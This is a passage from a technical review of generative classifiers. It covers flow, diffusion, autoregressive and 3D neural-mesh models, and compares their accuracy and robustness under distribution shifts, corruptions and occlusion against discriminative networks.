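Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, point out that plain likelihood training pulls each image towards the centre of its own class but does not push it away from the other centres. They added a term that does, with an adjustable weight $\beta$. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, applied the method to ImageNet:

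| Model | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$ | 67.3% | 4.34 |
| $\beta=4$ | 73.7% | 8.72 |
| Class term only ($\beta=\infty$) | 76.3% | 47.0 |
| ResNet-50, discriminative | 77.4% | – |

Storing a colour value without any model takes 8 bits, so from $\beta=4$ onwards these models describe images worse than if they gave every possible image the same probability. They gain classification accuracy by giving up the density modelling that was supposed to make them robust. Mackowiak and colleagues report that their models were better at flagging attacked and unfamiliar images, but that earlier findings of immunity to attacks and better generalisation under shift do not hold on ImageNet.

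A better density model made this compromise largely unnecessary. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) used a close relative of the diffusion models that Li, Kumar and Pathak later turned into classifiers. They gave the model the label as an extra input and trained it for likelihood, without a separate class term. It reached 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 3.11 bits per dimension, even though the class is still worth only 3.3 of about 9,600 bits per image. A good enough model can therefore learn the class despite the small reward that Fetaya and colleagues identified. The model also correctly assigned lower likelihood to blends of two images than to real images.

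Neither improvement made the classifier robust. It misclassified every image in a test of 216 attacked ones, so the high likelihood of blends cannot be what makes such models vulnerable. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which applies artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images:

| Classifier | No corruption | All corruptions | All except noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, discriminative | 95.4% | 74.4% | 80.2% |
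| Score-based, generative | 95.0% | 76.2% | 75.7% |

The generative classifier is ahead only because it handles noise better. If the benchmark has its usual 15 corruptions, the averages imply accuracy on noisy images of about 78% against 51%. This advantage is unsurprising because the model learns by removing noise from images. Training a discriminative network with AugMix helped far more, raising accuracy across all corruptions to 89.1%.

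Zimmermann and colleagues suggest two reasons why ABS resisted attacks on MNIST when their own classifier did not on photographs. The first is that Euclidean distance measures the difference between two digits reasonably well but works poorly for photographs, where a small camera movement changes most of the pixels. If so, a physical renderer that compares raw pixels would have the same problem, and comparing features that change less would work better. The second possible reason is that ABS must represent each image with eight numbers, whereas their model's internal code is as large as the image. A renderer controlled by a few variables for pose and lighting would share this advantage with ABS.

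## Diffusion and autoregressive classifiers under natural shifts

Performance under attacks and artificial corruptions on small images is weak evidence of how a generative classifier would handle slides from another hospital or drawings of familiar objects. Since 2023, several groups have tested such shifts by turning large image generators into classifiers. These generators contain no physics, so any advantage they have over discriminative networks must come from modelling $p(x\mid y)$ or from some other feature of theirs.

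### How a diffusion model classifies

During training, a diffusion model receives an image $x$ mixed with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where the noise level $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000 and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. It also receives a label $c$, and it outputs an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)$ of the noise. The label helps because a grey smear is easier to clean up if one knows that it is a dog.

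Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used such models as classifiers without any further training. They add noise to the test image, let the model predict the noise under every label, repeat this for $N$ samples of noise, and pick the label with the smallest average error:

$$\hat y=\arg\min_c\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big\lVert\epsilon_i-\epsilon_\theta(x_{t_i},c)\big\rVert^2$$

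An estimate of the noise implies an estimate of the clean image, $\tilde x=(x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and the two errors are proportional:

$$\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$$

The classifier in effect redraws the picture under each label and picks the label whose version is closest to the original. Unlike render-and-compare, it doesn't need to search for pose or lighting, because it starts each redrawing from a noisy copy of the picture, which still contains the rough layout.

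The average error gives a lower bound on $\log p(x\mid c)$ if each noise level has the exact weight that the bound requires. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues weight all levels equally instead, because the exact weights lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 74.0% on ImageNet and from 33.9% to 24.7% on ObjectNet. The exact weights emphasise low noise levels, where the errors mostly concern fine detail. This fits the earlier finding that likelihood training gives the class very little weight compared with everything else in the image.

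The method uses the same noise samples for every label because the error depends far more on the noise sample than on the label. Suppose one sample gives errors of 0.210 for the right label and 0.214 for a wrong one, and another gives 0.350 and 0.353. The right label has the lower error on both samples. But if each label had its own noise, the wrong label might be tested on the first sample and the right label on the second, and the wrong label's error would then be lower by 0.136.

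Even so, the method is slow. To save time, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues test each label 25 times, then test only the best five another 225 times each. With 100 classes this takes 3,625 runs of the network. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, by Chen, Inouye and Gao, puts the computation at about 415,000 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations) per image, about 100,000 times the 4.1 GFLOPs of a ResNet-50. With the image generator Stable Diffusion and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, classifying one image takes about 1,000 seconds on a single graphics card.

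### First results on ImageNet variants

To compare the approach fairly with discriminative networks, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, as were all the networks in the table.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 63.2% | 36.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 65.5% | 39.1% | 4.7% |
| ViT-L/32 | 77.9% | 64.4% | 32.1% | 11.9% |
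| ViT-B/16 | 81.2% | 69.6% | 39.9% | 20.8% |
| Diffusion, 512-pixel images | 79.1% | 66.7% | 33.9% | 30.2% |

On ImageNet-A, the diffusion classifier's accuracy was 15 to 25 points above the trend line for discriminative models. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues believed this was the first substantial effective robustness achieved without extra training data. They found none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The ImageNet-A result also depended on resolution. With 256-pixel images, accuracy was 20.0%, about the same as ViT-B/16's.

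ImageNet-A is a weak test of robustness because it consists of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Suppose a ResNet misclassifies 200 of 1,000 photographs, and two other classifiers are also 80% accurate on the full set. One resembles the ResNet and fails on 150 of those 200 photographs, while the other makes unrelated mistakes and fails on 40. On the selected photographs, the first is 25% accurate and the second 80%, although they are equally accurate on the full set and there has been no distribution shift.

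Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and there is some evidence for it. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) compared different classifiers' errors on images whose shape suggests one class and whose texture suggests another. The discriminative models tended to misclassify the same images as each other, while the generative models misclassified different images, closer to those that people get wrong. A generative classifier's high accuracy on ImageNet-A may therefore partly reflect that it makes different mistakes from a ResNet.

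Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues also compared three ways of using a generator, which correspond to the three places where physics can enter a classifier. They used Stable Diffusion, which was trained on captioned web images, in the decision rule described above. They then trained one ResNet-50 on Stable Diffusion's internal features of labelled photographs, and another on images generated by Stable Diffusion.

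| Use of Stable Diffusion | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| In the decision rule | 61.4% | 43.4% |
| As the input representation | 56.6% | 10.2% |
| As the source of training data | 18.9% | 5.2% |

The large differences are a reason not to assume that the same knowledge is equally useful in all three places. But each row shows only one way of using that knowledge. The second row uses features from a single layer at a single noise level, and better features or more varied generated pictures might do much better. Unlike with Stable Diffusion, someone producing training data with a physical renderer can deliberately set the lighting and viewpoint.

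### Shape bias and training on web data

Jaini and colleagues compared three text-to-image generators with 52 discriminative models and data from 90 people on 17 out-of-distribution datasets. Two of the generators, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. The third, Parti, is autoregressive, so it predicts an image piece by piece. The generators classified each picture by comparing descriptions such as "A bad photo of a dog". Twelve datasets contain graded distortions such as blur and noise, and the other five contain sketches, silhouettes and similar images.

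Shape bias is measured on images whose shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the texture of an elephant's skin. It is the proportion of decisions that match the shape ("cat") among those that match either the shape or the texture ("elephant"). People averaged 96%.

| Classifier | Shape bias | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
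| CLIP, one description per class | 80% | 55% |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions per class | 57% | 71% |
| ViT-22B, 4 billion training images | 87% | 80% |
| ViT-L, trained on the larger ImageNet-21K | 42% | 73% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, noise added in training | 57% | 57% |
| ResNet-50, noise added in training and testing | 78% | 43% |

Imagen and Stable Diffusion came close to human accuracy across the 17 datasets. The other results in the table don't support attributing this to the two models' human-like reliance on shape. Using 80 descriptions instead of one raised CLIP's accuracy by 16 points and lowered its shape bias by 23. ViT-L was more accurate than Imagen with less than half the shape bias.

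The last two rows come from an experiment on the source of the shape bias. Jaini and colleagues suspected that diffusion noise causes it, because the noise hides fine texture before it hides an object's outline. Adding diffusion-style noise to both training and test images raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21% to 78%, so a classifier can get much of this bias without being generative. But its OOD accuracy fell by 13 points, probably because noise at test time also removes useful information.

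Training data is a larger problem for the comparison. The three generators learned from huge collections of captioned images, so it is as hard to say what is out-of-distribution for them as it was for CLIP. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that only 3.4% of ImageNet test images would pass the filters used to select Stable Diffusion's training data. But most of the others fail because of low resolution, and a larger copy of the same photo could have passed. The generators also differ from the discriminative models in size, resolution and language encoder, and Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the results to any single factor.

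### Five benchmarks with models trained from scratch

Li, Kumar and Pathak removed most of this confound by training both kinds of classifier from scratch on the same data. They used four image datasets and one text dataset, CivilComments. The task in CivilComments is to identify toxic online comments, and mentions of certain demographic groups can act as shortcuts. They trained diffusion models for images and, for text, an autoregressive model that takes a label first and then predicts the comment word by word. The predicted label is the one that makes the comment most probable.

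The discriminative methods were ordinary training and three methods designed to counter shortcuts, none of which used labels for the shortcut feature. Li, Kumar and Pathak chose all settings by in-distribution accuracy, because one rarely knows the shift in advance. In the table, "shifted" means worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon, the microscope slides from a new hospital, where it means out-of-distribution accuracy. For FMoW, the satellite images, it means accuracy for the worst region in later years.

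| Dataset | Ordinary, in-distribution | Ordinary, shifted | Best discriminative, shifted | Generative, in-distribution | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

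The generative classifier did best under shift on all five benchmarks, which is the strongest evidence so far that generative modelling can help without physics. The size of the benefit varies a great deal, though. On CelebA, training on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people came within half a point of the generative classifier.

When Li, Kumar and Pathak plotted many training runs, the generative classifiers for Waterbirds and FMoW were on the same line as the discriminative ones, but further along it. They had learned the task better, so the Waterbirds result, the most dramatic, is not effective robustness. The generative classifiers were above the line on CelebA and CivilComments, and on two further datasets, Living-17 and Entity-30, where the test images show different subtypes of each class from those in training.

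They call the trend on Camelyon noisy. The generative result, 90.8%, is within the wide range that surveys found for discriminative networks on this dataset, so its 12.5-point gain over one set of networks is weaker evidence than it looks.

On CivilComments, the generative classifier gained 8.1 points on the worst group but lost 10.8 points in-distribution. If a shift mixes ordinary comments with extra comments from the worst group, and that group is the same for both classifiers, the generative classifier has the higher overall accuracy only when the extra comments make up more than 57% of the mixture. That would be an extreme shift, though someone who cares about the treatment of each group might still prefer the generative classifier under a milder one.

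### Why the generative classifiers did better

Li, Kumar and Pathak argue that a discriminative network can rely on a shortcut, while a generative model must explain the whole input. If so, the discriminative network should soon stop learning from examples that the shortcut classifies correctly. They tested this on CivilComments by measuring the gradient for each example, which indicates how strongly the example is still changing the model's weights. In the discriminative network, the majority group's gradient soon fell almost to zero, while the minority group's started high and later declined. In the generative model, the two groups' gradients stayed similar and rose slightly.

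Their explanation predicts this, but the evidence is indirect. A generative model can always make a particular comment slightly more probable, so its gradients would stay large even if it were learning only grammar and spelling.

A more informative test moves the label. The same network, with the same number of parameters, can read the label before the comment or predict it afterwards. These arrangements correspond to two ways of writing the same joint probability:

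$$p(x,y)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

A perfect model would give the same classifier whether the label came before or after the text. With the label first, in-distribution accuracy was 79.8% and worst-group accuracy was 61.4%. With the label last, the figures were 91.7% and 35.4%, almost the same as for a network that predicted only the label (91.4% and 35.7%). Learning to model the text was therefore not enough to reduce reliance on the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy improved, and in-distribution accuracy fell, only when the model had to predict the text given the label.

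This comparison exaggerates the practical benefit. The separate discriminative network in the main table, which had a different architecture, reached 53.3% on the worst group, so the gain over a good discriminative baseline is about 8 points, not 26.

Model size is another possible explanation for the image results, because the diffusion model has 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 has 26 million. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained larger ResNets, up to ResNet-152, but the extra size made no difference on Waterbirds or Camelyon and helped on FMoW only up to ResNet-101. These experiments make size an unlikely explanation but don't rule it out, because a ResNet-152 is still several times smaller than the diffusion model and has a different architecture. The text results are clearer evidence against size as the explanation, because the generative model was the smaller of the two in the main comparison.

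The diffusion models were trained from scratch, but they work on images compressed by an autoencoder that had already been trained on outside data. To check the autoencoder's influence, Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced it with principal component analysis, which they fitted separately to each dataset and used to summarise each patch of 8 by 8 pixels with four numbers. Accuracy on the shifted Camelyon slides rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, and results on CelebA also improved, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%.

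They conclude that the pretrained autoencoder has no consistent effect. That seems fair for the three datasets together, but in the most striking result, the 47-point gain on Waterbirds, up to 18 points may depend on outside data. Some of the 18 may instead reflect the cruder compression of principal components, which can only add up fixed patterns. The remaining gain of about 29 points is still large.

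In practice, most people would start from a pretrained discriminative network. Li, Kumar and Pathak tested this on CelebA with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled images. It did better than the same network trained from scratch, but it had less effective robustness than the generative classifier, which was not pretrained.

### An autoregressive image classifier

If the benefit came from modelling $p(x\mid y)$ as such, it should not matter much which kind of generator does the modelling. Chen, Inouye and Gao tested this with a visual autoregressive (VAR) model. It converts an image into 680 discrete codes, or tokens, arranged in grids from coarse to fine, and predicts each grid $r_k$ from the coarser ones and the label:

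$$p(x\mid y)=\prod_k p(r_k\mid r_1,\dots,r_{k-1},y)$$

The network computes the whole product in one run per label, without averaging over noise. Chen, Inouye and Gao also discard unlikely labels after the coarse grids and fine-tune the model to distinguish right labels from wrong ones. Their classifier needs about 4,600 GFLOPs per image, 89 times less than the diffusion classifier but over 1,000 times more than a ResNet-50.

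They compared it with other classifiers trained on ImageNet, using 100 classes. The table pairs each generative classifier with a ResNet of similar in-distribution accuracy, so the difference within a pair is a rough estimate of effective robustness.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 90.0% | 81.3% | 40.9% | 46.1% | 30.6% | 5.1% |
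| Diffusion | 90.3% | 80.6% | 38.3% | 53.7% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 88.4% | 79.1% | 41.2% | 43.8% | 26.0% | 3.6% |
| Autoregressive | 89.3% | 79.3% | 33.1% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| ViT-L/32 | 91.9% | 83.9% | 51.3% | 55.2% | 30.4% | 14.4% |

To save computing time, Chen, Inouye and Gao used only ten images per class for the shifted datasets, or about 1,000 images each. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent images is

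$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 1.6 points for an accuracy of 50% and 1,000 images, so the 95% interval is about 3 points either way. For the difference between two classifiers it would be about 4.4 points if they were tested on separate images. Here both see the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. If they disagree about whether an image is a hit or a miss in 20% of cases, the interval for the difference is a little under 3 points. These figures cover only the choice of images. The choice of 100 classes adds more uncertainty about how the classifiers would do on all 1,000.

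The diffusion classifier's leads over ResNet-34 on sketches (7.6 points) and ImageNet-A (11.1 points) are too large to be due to chance, though its small deficits on the other three datasets could be. Chen, Inouye and Gao describe the diffusion classifier as significantly better on sketches than every discriminative model except ViT-L/32. But its lead over ViT-B/16, which reached 52.0%, is 1.7 points, well within the sampling error.

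The autoregressive classifier was clearly worse than ResNet-18 on sketches and on ImageNet-R's renditions, and clearly better only on ImageNet-A. Because this classifier is also generative, Chen, Inouye and Gao conclude that the diffusion model's advantage on sketches probably comes from learning to remove noise rather than from being generative. Jaini and colleagues' results also suggest this, since Parti, the autoregressive generator, had much lower OOD accuracy than the two diffusion models.

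The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Chen, Inouye and Gao also tested a classifier built on MeanFlow, a related type of generator that also learns from noisy images, and it classified only 3.9% of the sketches correctly. But it was a poor classifier in general, scoring 50.3% on ImageNet, so its result on sketches is only weak evidence against the explanation.

In the autoregressive model, a change to the image too small to see altered 69% of the tokens, which made the likelihoods unstable. Averaging the likelihood over slightly noisy copies of the image raised the basic model's accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3% on ImageNet and from 36.0% to 40.4% on sketches. The fine-tuning improved accuracy on ImageNet but slightly reduced it on sketches. So part of the difference between the two generators may come from the discrete tokens and the fine-tuning.

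A better generator is not always a better classifier. In Chen, Inouye and Gao's tests, larger VAR models generated more realistic images, but ImageNet accuracy without fine-tuning fell from 83.3% for the smallest model to 65.0% for the largest. They suggest that a larger model can predict the fine detail from the coarse grids even under the wrong label, so the label makes less difference. Li, Kumar and Pathak found that larger generative models helped on FMoW and CivilComments but reduced OOD accuracy on Camelyon.

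### Generated snow and cartoons

Dünkel and colleagues ran the diffusion classifier on part of CNS-Bench, their collection of generated images with gradual shifts. Because the classifier requires so much computation, they tested only two shifts, snow and cartoon style, at four strengths, using about 12,000 images. The diffusion model and the discriminative networks were all trained on ImageNet.

Average accuracy fell by 10.6 points for the diffusion classifier, compared with 7 for an ordinary vision transformer and 5 for one pretrained to fill in missing parts of images. The gap widened as the shifts became stronger. These drops are not corrected for in-distribution accuracy, and two shifts are a narrow basis for a general ranking. Stable Diffusion generated the test images, and it is unclear whether that helps or harms a classifier built on another diffusion model.

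The available labels may partly explain why the same kind of classifier does well on sketches and badly on cartoons. ImageNet has a class "comic book", and Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may choose it for cartoon-style pictures. A generative classifier has to account for the whole picture, so for a cartoon of a dog, "comic book" might explain more of the pixels than "dog" does. The 100 classes that Chen, Inouye and Gao used for sketches do not include "comic book", so this mistake was impossible there. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it would not account for the results on snow.

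### Results by type of shift

Most of these findings are compatible when grouped by type of shift. The best evidence for generative classifiers concerns shortcuts and changes in the make-up of the data, as in CelebA and CivilComments. For these shifts, the advantage has a plausible mechanism and appears with both diffusion and autoregressive models. However, all of this evidence comes from one research group, whose Gaussian analysis predicts that the advantage will disappear when the core feature is unreliable.

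The diffusion classifier shows no sign of an advantage on ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs of the same classes. It also did no better than discriminative networks on ObjectNet, which is harder to explain because ObjectNet's random backgrounds should penalise networks that use the background as a shortcut. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint, which may hurt the diffusion classifier enough to cancel whatever it gains from ignoring the background.

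When the shift changes an object's appearance, the results seem to depend on what the generator can draw. Imagen was as accurate as people on blurred images but much worse on images that kept only the fine detail. All three generators tested by Jaini and colleagues were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and they also had trouble drawing "an upside-down image of a dog".

A generator used as a classifier may even give a better score to a class because it cannot draw it. Jaini and colleagues tried using another image generator, Muse, as a classifier, and its accuracy was close to chance even on undistorted pictures. In their example, a bottle with the texture of a bear, Muse failed to draw a realistic aeroplane, car or truck and left the picture almost unchanged, so those labels had the smallest mismatch. A small mismatch is therefore evidence for a class only if the model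 can draw that class.

Explicit geometry could also help with rotation, another change in pose, because a model with a variable for orientation can represent an upside-down dog by changing one number.

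## Object recognition with explicit three-dimensional models

A neural mesh model has such a variable for orientation. It builds in an object's shape and the rules of projection, and learns only the appearance of the object's parts from photographs. Researchers have used these models to estimate an object's pose and to classify it, and have compared them with ordinary networks under several kinds of shift.

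### How a neural mesh model works

*NeMo* (Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2021) introduced the method for pose estimation, where the category is known and the task is to find the object's orientation relative to the camera. It uses a mesh, which is a surface made of points, called vertices, joined by triangles. NeMo stores a feature vector $\theta_r$ at each vertex $r$, where a graphics program would store a colour. This vector is a list of numbers that summarises the typical appearance of that part of the object.

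A ResNet-50 with two extra layers turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors $f_i$, with one-eighth of the picture's resolution. For a candidate pose $m$, the program projects the mesh onto the grid and compares each location $i$ under the mesh with the vertex $r(i)$ that lands there. It compares all other locations with a background vector $\beta$. If all the Gaussians in the model have the same variance, the best pose is the one that minimises

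$$L(m)=\sum_{i\in\text{object}}\min\big(\lVert f_i-\theta_{r(i)}\rVert^2,\ \lVert f_i-\beta\rVert^2+c\big)+\sum_{i\in\text{background}}\lVert f_i-\beta\rVert^2$$

The minimum in the first sum is the occluder term. It lets a location inside the object's outline count as background, with a penalty $c$ that depends on the assumed frequency of occlusion.

Suppose a car covers 100 locations and a bush hides 60 of them. In the correct pose, the 40 visible locations have a mismatch of 0.2 each and the hidden ones 1.5 each. In a wrong pose, the visible locations have a mismatch of 1.0 each and the hidden ones happen to have 0.95 each. Without the occluder term, the totals are 98 for the correct pose and 97 for the wrong one, so the hidden locations cause the wrong pose to be chosen. The occluder term lets any location count as background with a mismatch of 0.9 instead. The totals then become 62 for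 the correct pose and 90 for the wrong one, so the correct pose is chosen.

To find the best pose, NeMo computes the loss for 144 starting poses spread over all directions, then refines the one with the lowest loss by gradient descent. In one version of NeMo, 86.7% of the estimates were within 30 degrees of the true pose with 144 starting poses, compared with 80.4% with six and 54.9% with one.

Training requires photographs labelled with the object's pose, because the pose determines where each vertex appears in the image. The training objective is contrastive, like CLIP's. It makes the features of the same part similar across different cars, and different from the features of other parts and the background. If the front and back wheels had the same features, a car facing left would fit almost as well as one facing right.

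The forward model predicts features rather than pixels. Earlier render-and-compare systems that predicted pixels needed a detailed mesh for every variant of an object, and their searches often stopped at a wrong pose. Comparing features avoids much of this trouble, but the physical model then describes geometry and leaves out lighting, colour and weather, which affect the result only through the network's features.

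The same loss can serve to classify a picture. The program fits the mesh of every class $y$ and picks the class whose best fit has the smallest loss:

$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\ \min_m L_y(m)$$

This uses the single best pose in place of the integral over nuisance variables.

### Pose estimation under occlusion

Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille tested NeMo on PASCAL3D+, a set of pose-labelled photographs of 12 categories of man-made object, and on a version with people, animals and other things pasted over the objects. One baseline was a separate ResNet-50 for each category, with the same backbone and training data as NeMo, that classified each picture into one of a set of pose bins. The other was StarMap, which finds key points in the picture and aligns a three-dimensional object with them. Each cell gives the percentage of estimates within 30 degrees of the true pose, then the percentage within 10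 degrees.

| Share of the object hidden | None | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.6 / 43.9 | 73.2 / 28.1 | 58.4 / 18.6 | 43.1 / 9.9 |
| StarMap | 89.4 / 59.5 | 71.1 / 34.4 | 47.2 / 13.9 | 22.9 / 3.7 |
| NeMo, detailed meshes | 84.1 / 60.4 | 73.1 / 45.1 | 59.9 / 30.2 | 41.3 / 14.5 |
| NeMo, one box per category | 86.1 / 61.0 | 76.0 / 46.3 | 63.9 / 32.0 | 46.8 / 17.1 |
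| NeMo, one box per subtype | 86.7 / 63.2 | 77.2 / 49.9 | 65.2 / 34.5 | 47.1 / 17.8 |

NeMo is far better than StarMap under heavy occlusion. Its main advantage over the ResNet is precision. With one box per category, NeMo leads the ResNet by 17 points within 10 degrees when nothing is hidden, but by only 7 points under the heaviest occlusion. Part of this lead has nothing to do with distribution shift, because the ResNet sorts poses into bins and can give only coarse answers. Within 30 degrees, NeMo with one box per category leads by at most 5.5 points, and the version with detailed meshes is slightly worse than the ResNet at two of the three levels of occlusion.

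These averages evidently give more weight to the more common categories, especially cars. Under the heaviest occlusion, NeMo with one box per category estimates pose to within 30 degrees for 61.8% of cars, compared with 42.0% for the ResNet. For trains, the ResNet does better, with 82.8% compared with 47.9% for NeMo. When all 12 categories are weighted equally, NeMo averages 44.8% and the ResNet 45.6%, so NeMo's advantage at this threshold disappears. Within 10 degrees, NeMo still does better, with 13.9% compared with 9.8%.

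### Unseen viewpoints

A change of viewpoint is a more direct test of the geometry. Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille trained all the models only on front and rear views and tested them on side views as well. For cars, the percentages within 10 degrees were:

| Method | Front and rear views | Side views |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.5% | 11.7% |
| StarMap | 93.7% | 34.2% |
| NeMo, one box per category | 96.3% | 78.8% |
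| NeMo, one box per subtype | 94.8% | 85.4% |

The comparison with the ResNet is unfair, because none of its training examples fell in the bins for side views, so it was never trained to predict them. StarMap also uses a three-dimensional object and doesn't have this handicap, but NeMo still scored 45 to 51 points higher. A picture taken at an angle from the front presumably shows enough of a car's side for NeMo to learn features for the vertices there, and projecting those vertices then gives the features' expected positions in a full side view. This is the clearest benefit of explicit geometry in any of these experiments. However, cars are an easy case for the method, since they are roughly box-shaped and NeMo is more precise on them than on any other category.

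### Separating the nuisances

Zhao and colleagues also labelled the poses in OOD-CV-v2, so researchers can use the dataset to test which changes a pose estimator can handle. They searched the web for pictures using phrases such as "car+hotdog", and three people then removed training pictures that resembled the unusual test pictures. For shape and pose, they also divided PASCAL3D+ into non-overlapping training and test sets. They trained a ResNet-50 and NeMo to estimate pose, both from random weights, so pretraining cannot explain the difference in their results. The table gives the percentage of estimates within 30 degrees of the true pose.

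| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | NeMo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 66.7% | 4.3 |
| Unusual shape | 43.5% | 51.7% | 8.2 |
| Unusual pose | 45.2% | 56.9% | 11.7 |
| Unusual texture | 51.4% | 52.6% | 1.2 |
| Unusual surroundings | 50.8% | 51.3% | 0.5 |
| Unusual weather | 49.5% | 49.8% | 0.3 |

NeMo improves most on shape and pose, the two geometric changes, and hardly at all on the three changes in appearance. Most of these figures have a standard deviation of two to three points, so the gains on appearance could easily be zero. The result for occlusion is less clear because Zhao and colleagues report NeMo's accuracy as 62.2% in one table and 50.8% in another, though both are well above the ResNet's 41.6%.

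One would expect this pattern from a model that represents geometry but not optics. It suggests combining the model with methods that alter the appearance of the training images. Training NeMo with one such method, AugMix, raised its accuracy in unusual weather from 49.8% to 56.7% without reducing the gains for shape and pose.

But the advantage does not appear in every test. *Neural Textured Deformable Meshes for Robust Analysis-by-Synthesis* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two methods on OOD-CV, apparently the smaller first version. Within 30 degrees, the ResNet averaged 51.8% and NeMo 48.1%, and NeMo led by only one point on unusual poses, 35.5% to 34.5%. Within 10 degrees, NeMo had the higher average, 21.7% to 18.1%.

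Accuracy falls much further when the system also has to find the object in the picture. Zhao and colleagues tested C2F-NF, another method that renders learned features, on this task. Its accuracy within 30 degrees fell from 58.7% on ordinary pictures to 15.9% on unusual poses. Faster R-CNN, a conventional detector, fell from 52.4% to 14.6%, so explicit geometry gave little protection against unusual poses. It helped more under occlusion, where C2F-NF reached 45.4% and Faster R-CNN 33.9%.

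### Classification by render-and-compare

Artur Jesslen, Guofeng Zhang and three co-authors turned neural mesh models into a classifier, RCNet, in a manuscript that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix. RCNet represents each class as a box with about 1,100 vertices and uses one feature extractor for all classes. The classifier is generative, but an extra training objective makes its features discriminative by pushing the average features of different classes apart. This is needed because a low loss for the correct class doesn't identify it if other classes fit equally well.

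The baselines were a ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and two transformers, Swin-T and ViT. All of them learned to predict pose as well as class, so they used pose labels, as RCNet did. Unlike RCNet, they were also trained with ordinary data augmentation. RCNet's extractor is a ResNet-50 with two added layers. According to the manuscript, ConvNeXt and ViT had massive pretraining. The test set was apparently the first version of OOD-CV.

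| Unusual feature | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | RCNet | Gain over ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 61.2% | 71.4% | 88.2% | 27.0 |
| Shape | 55.2% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 29.4 |
| Weather | 47.3% | 59.6% | 82.4% | 35.1 |
| Surroundings | 45.1% | 63.0% | 85.2% | 40.1 |
| Texture | 48.3% | 61.4% | 90.3% | 42.0 |

These gains are very large, but they follow the reverse order to those for pose estimation. RCNet gains least where the geometry changes and most where the appearance changes, even when compared with Swin-T, the best baseline. Explicit projection cannot explain this, since it does not model an object's texture or surroundings. The training probably matters more, because it makes the features of a part similar across differently coloured objects and distinct from the background, so a bus in strange surroundings can still match the features learned for buses.

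The baseline may also exaggerate the gains. The ResNet-50 averaged 51.4% over these five nuisances, whereas the ResNet-50 that Zhao and colleagues trained for their main experiments averaged 69.8% on the same five in OOD-CV-v2. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues used a different training procedure, cropped each picture to the object and tested on different pictures. Still, an 18-point difference between two versions of a standard baseline is a reason to treat a 35-point lead with caution.

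On PASCAL3D+ with 12 kinds of artificial corruption, RCNet's lead is smaller and varies more between corruptions. RCNet averaged 90.2%, ViT 87.6% and ResNet-50 78.7%. Much of the gap between RCNet and ResNet-50 comes from elastic distortion, which bends the image locally. RCNet scored 96.7% on it and ResNet-50 scored 46.4%. On artificial snow, RCNet did worse than all four baselines. The manuscript suggests that pretraining had already exposed some of the baselines to such corruptions. It leaves out noise because some baselines process their training images in a way that reduces noise.

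Fitting every class takes time, so a faster version of RCNet adds an ordinary classification layer. If this layer assigns a class at least 95% confidence, the program accepts that class. Otherwise it fits the meshes of the three most likely classes, and if none fits well it runs the full search. This reduces the computation by 88% on ordinary pictures but by only 25% on occluded ones, where the method is most needed.

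### Deformable meshes

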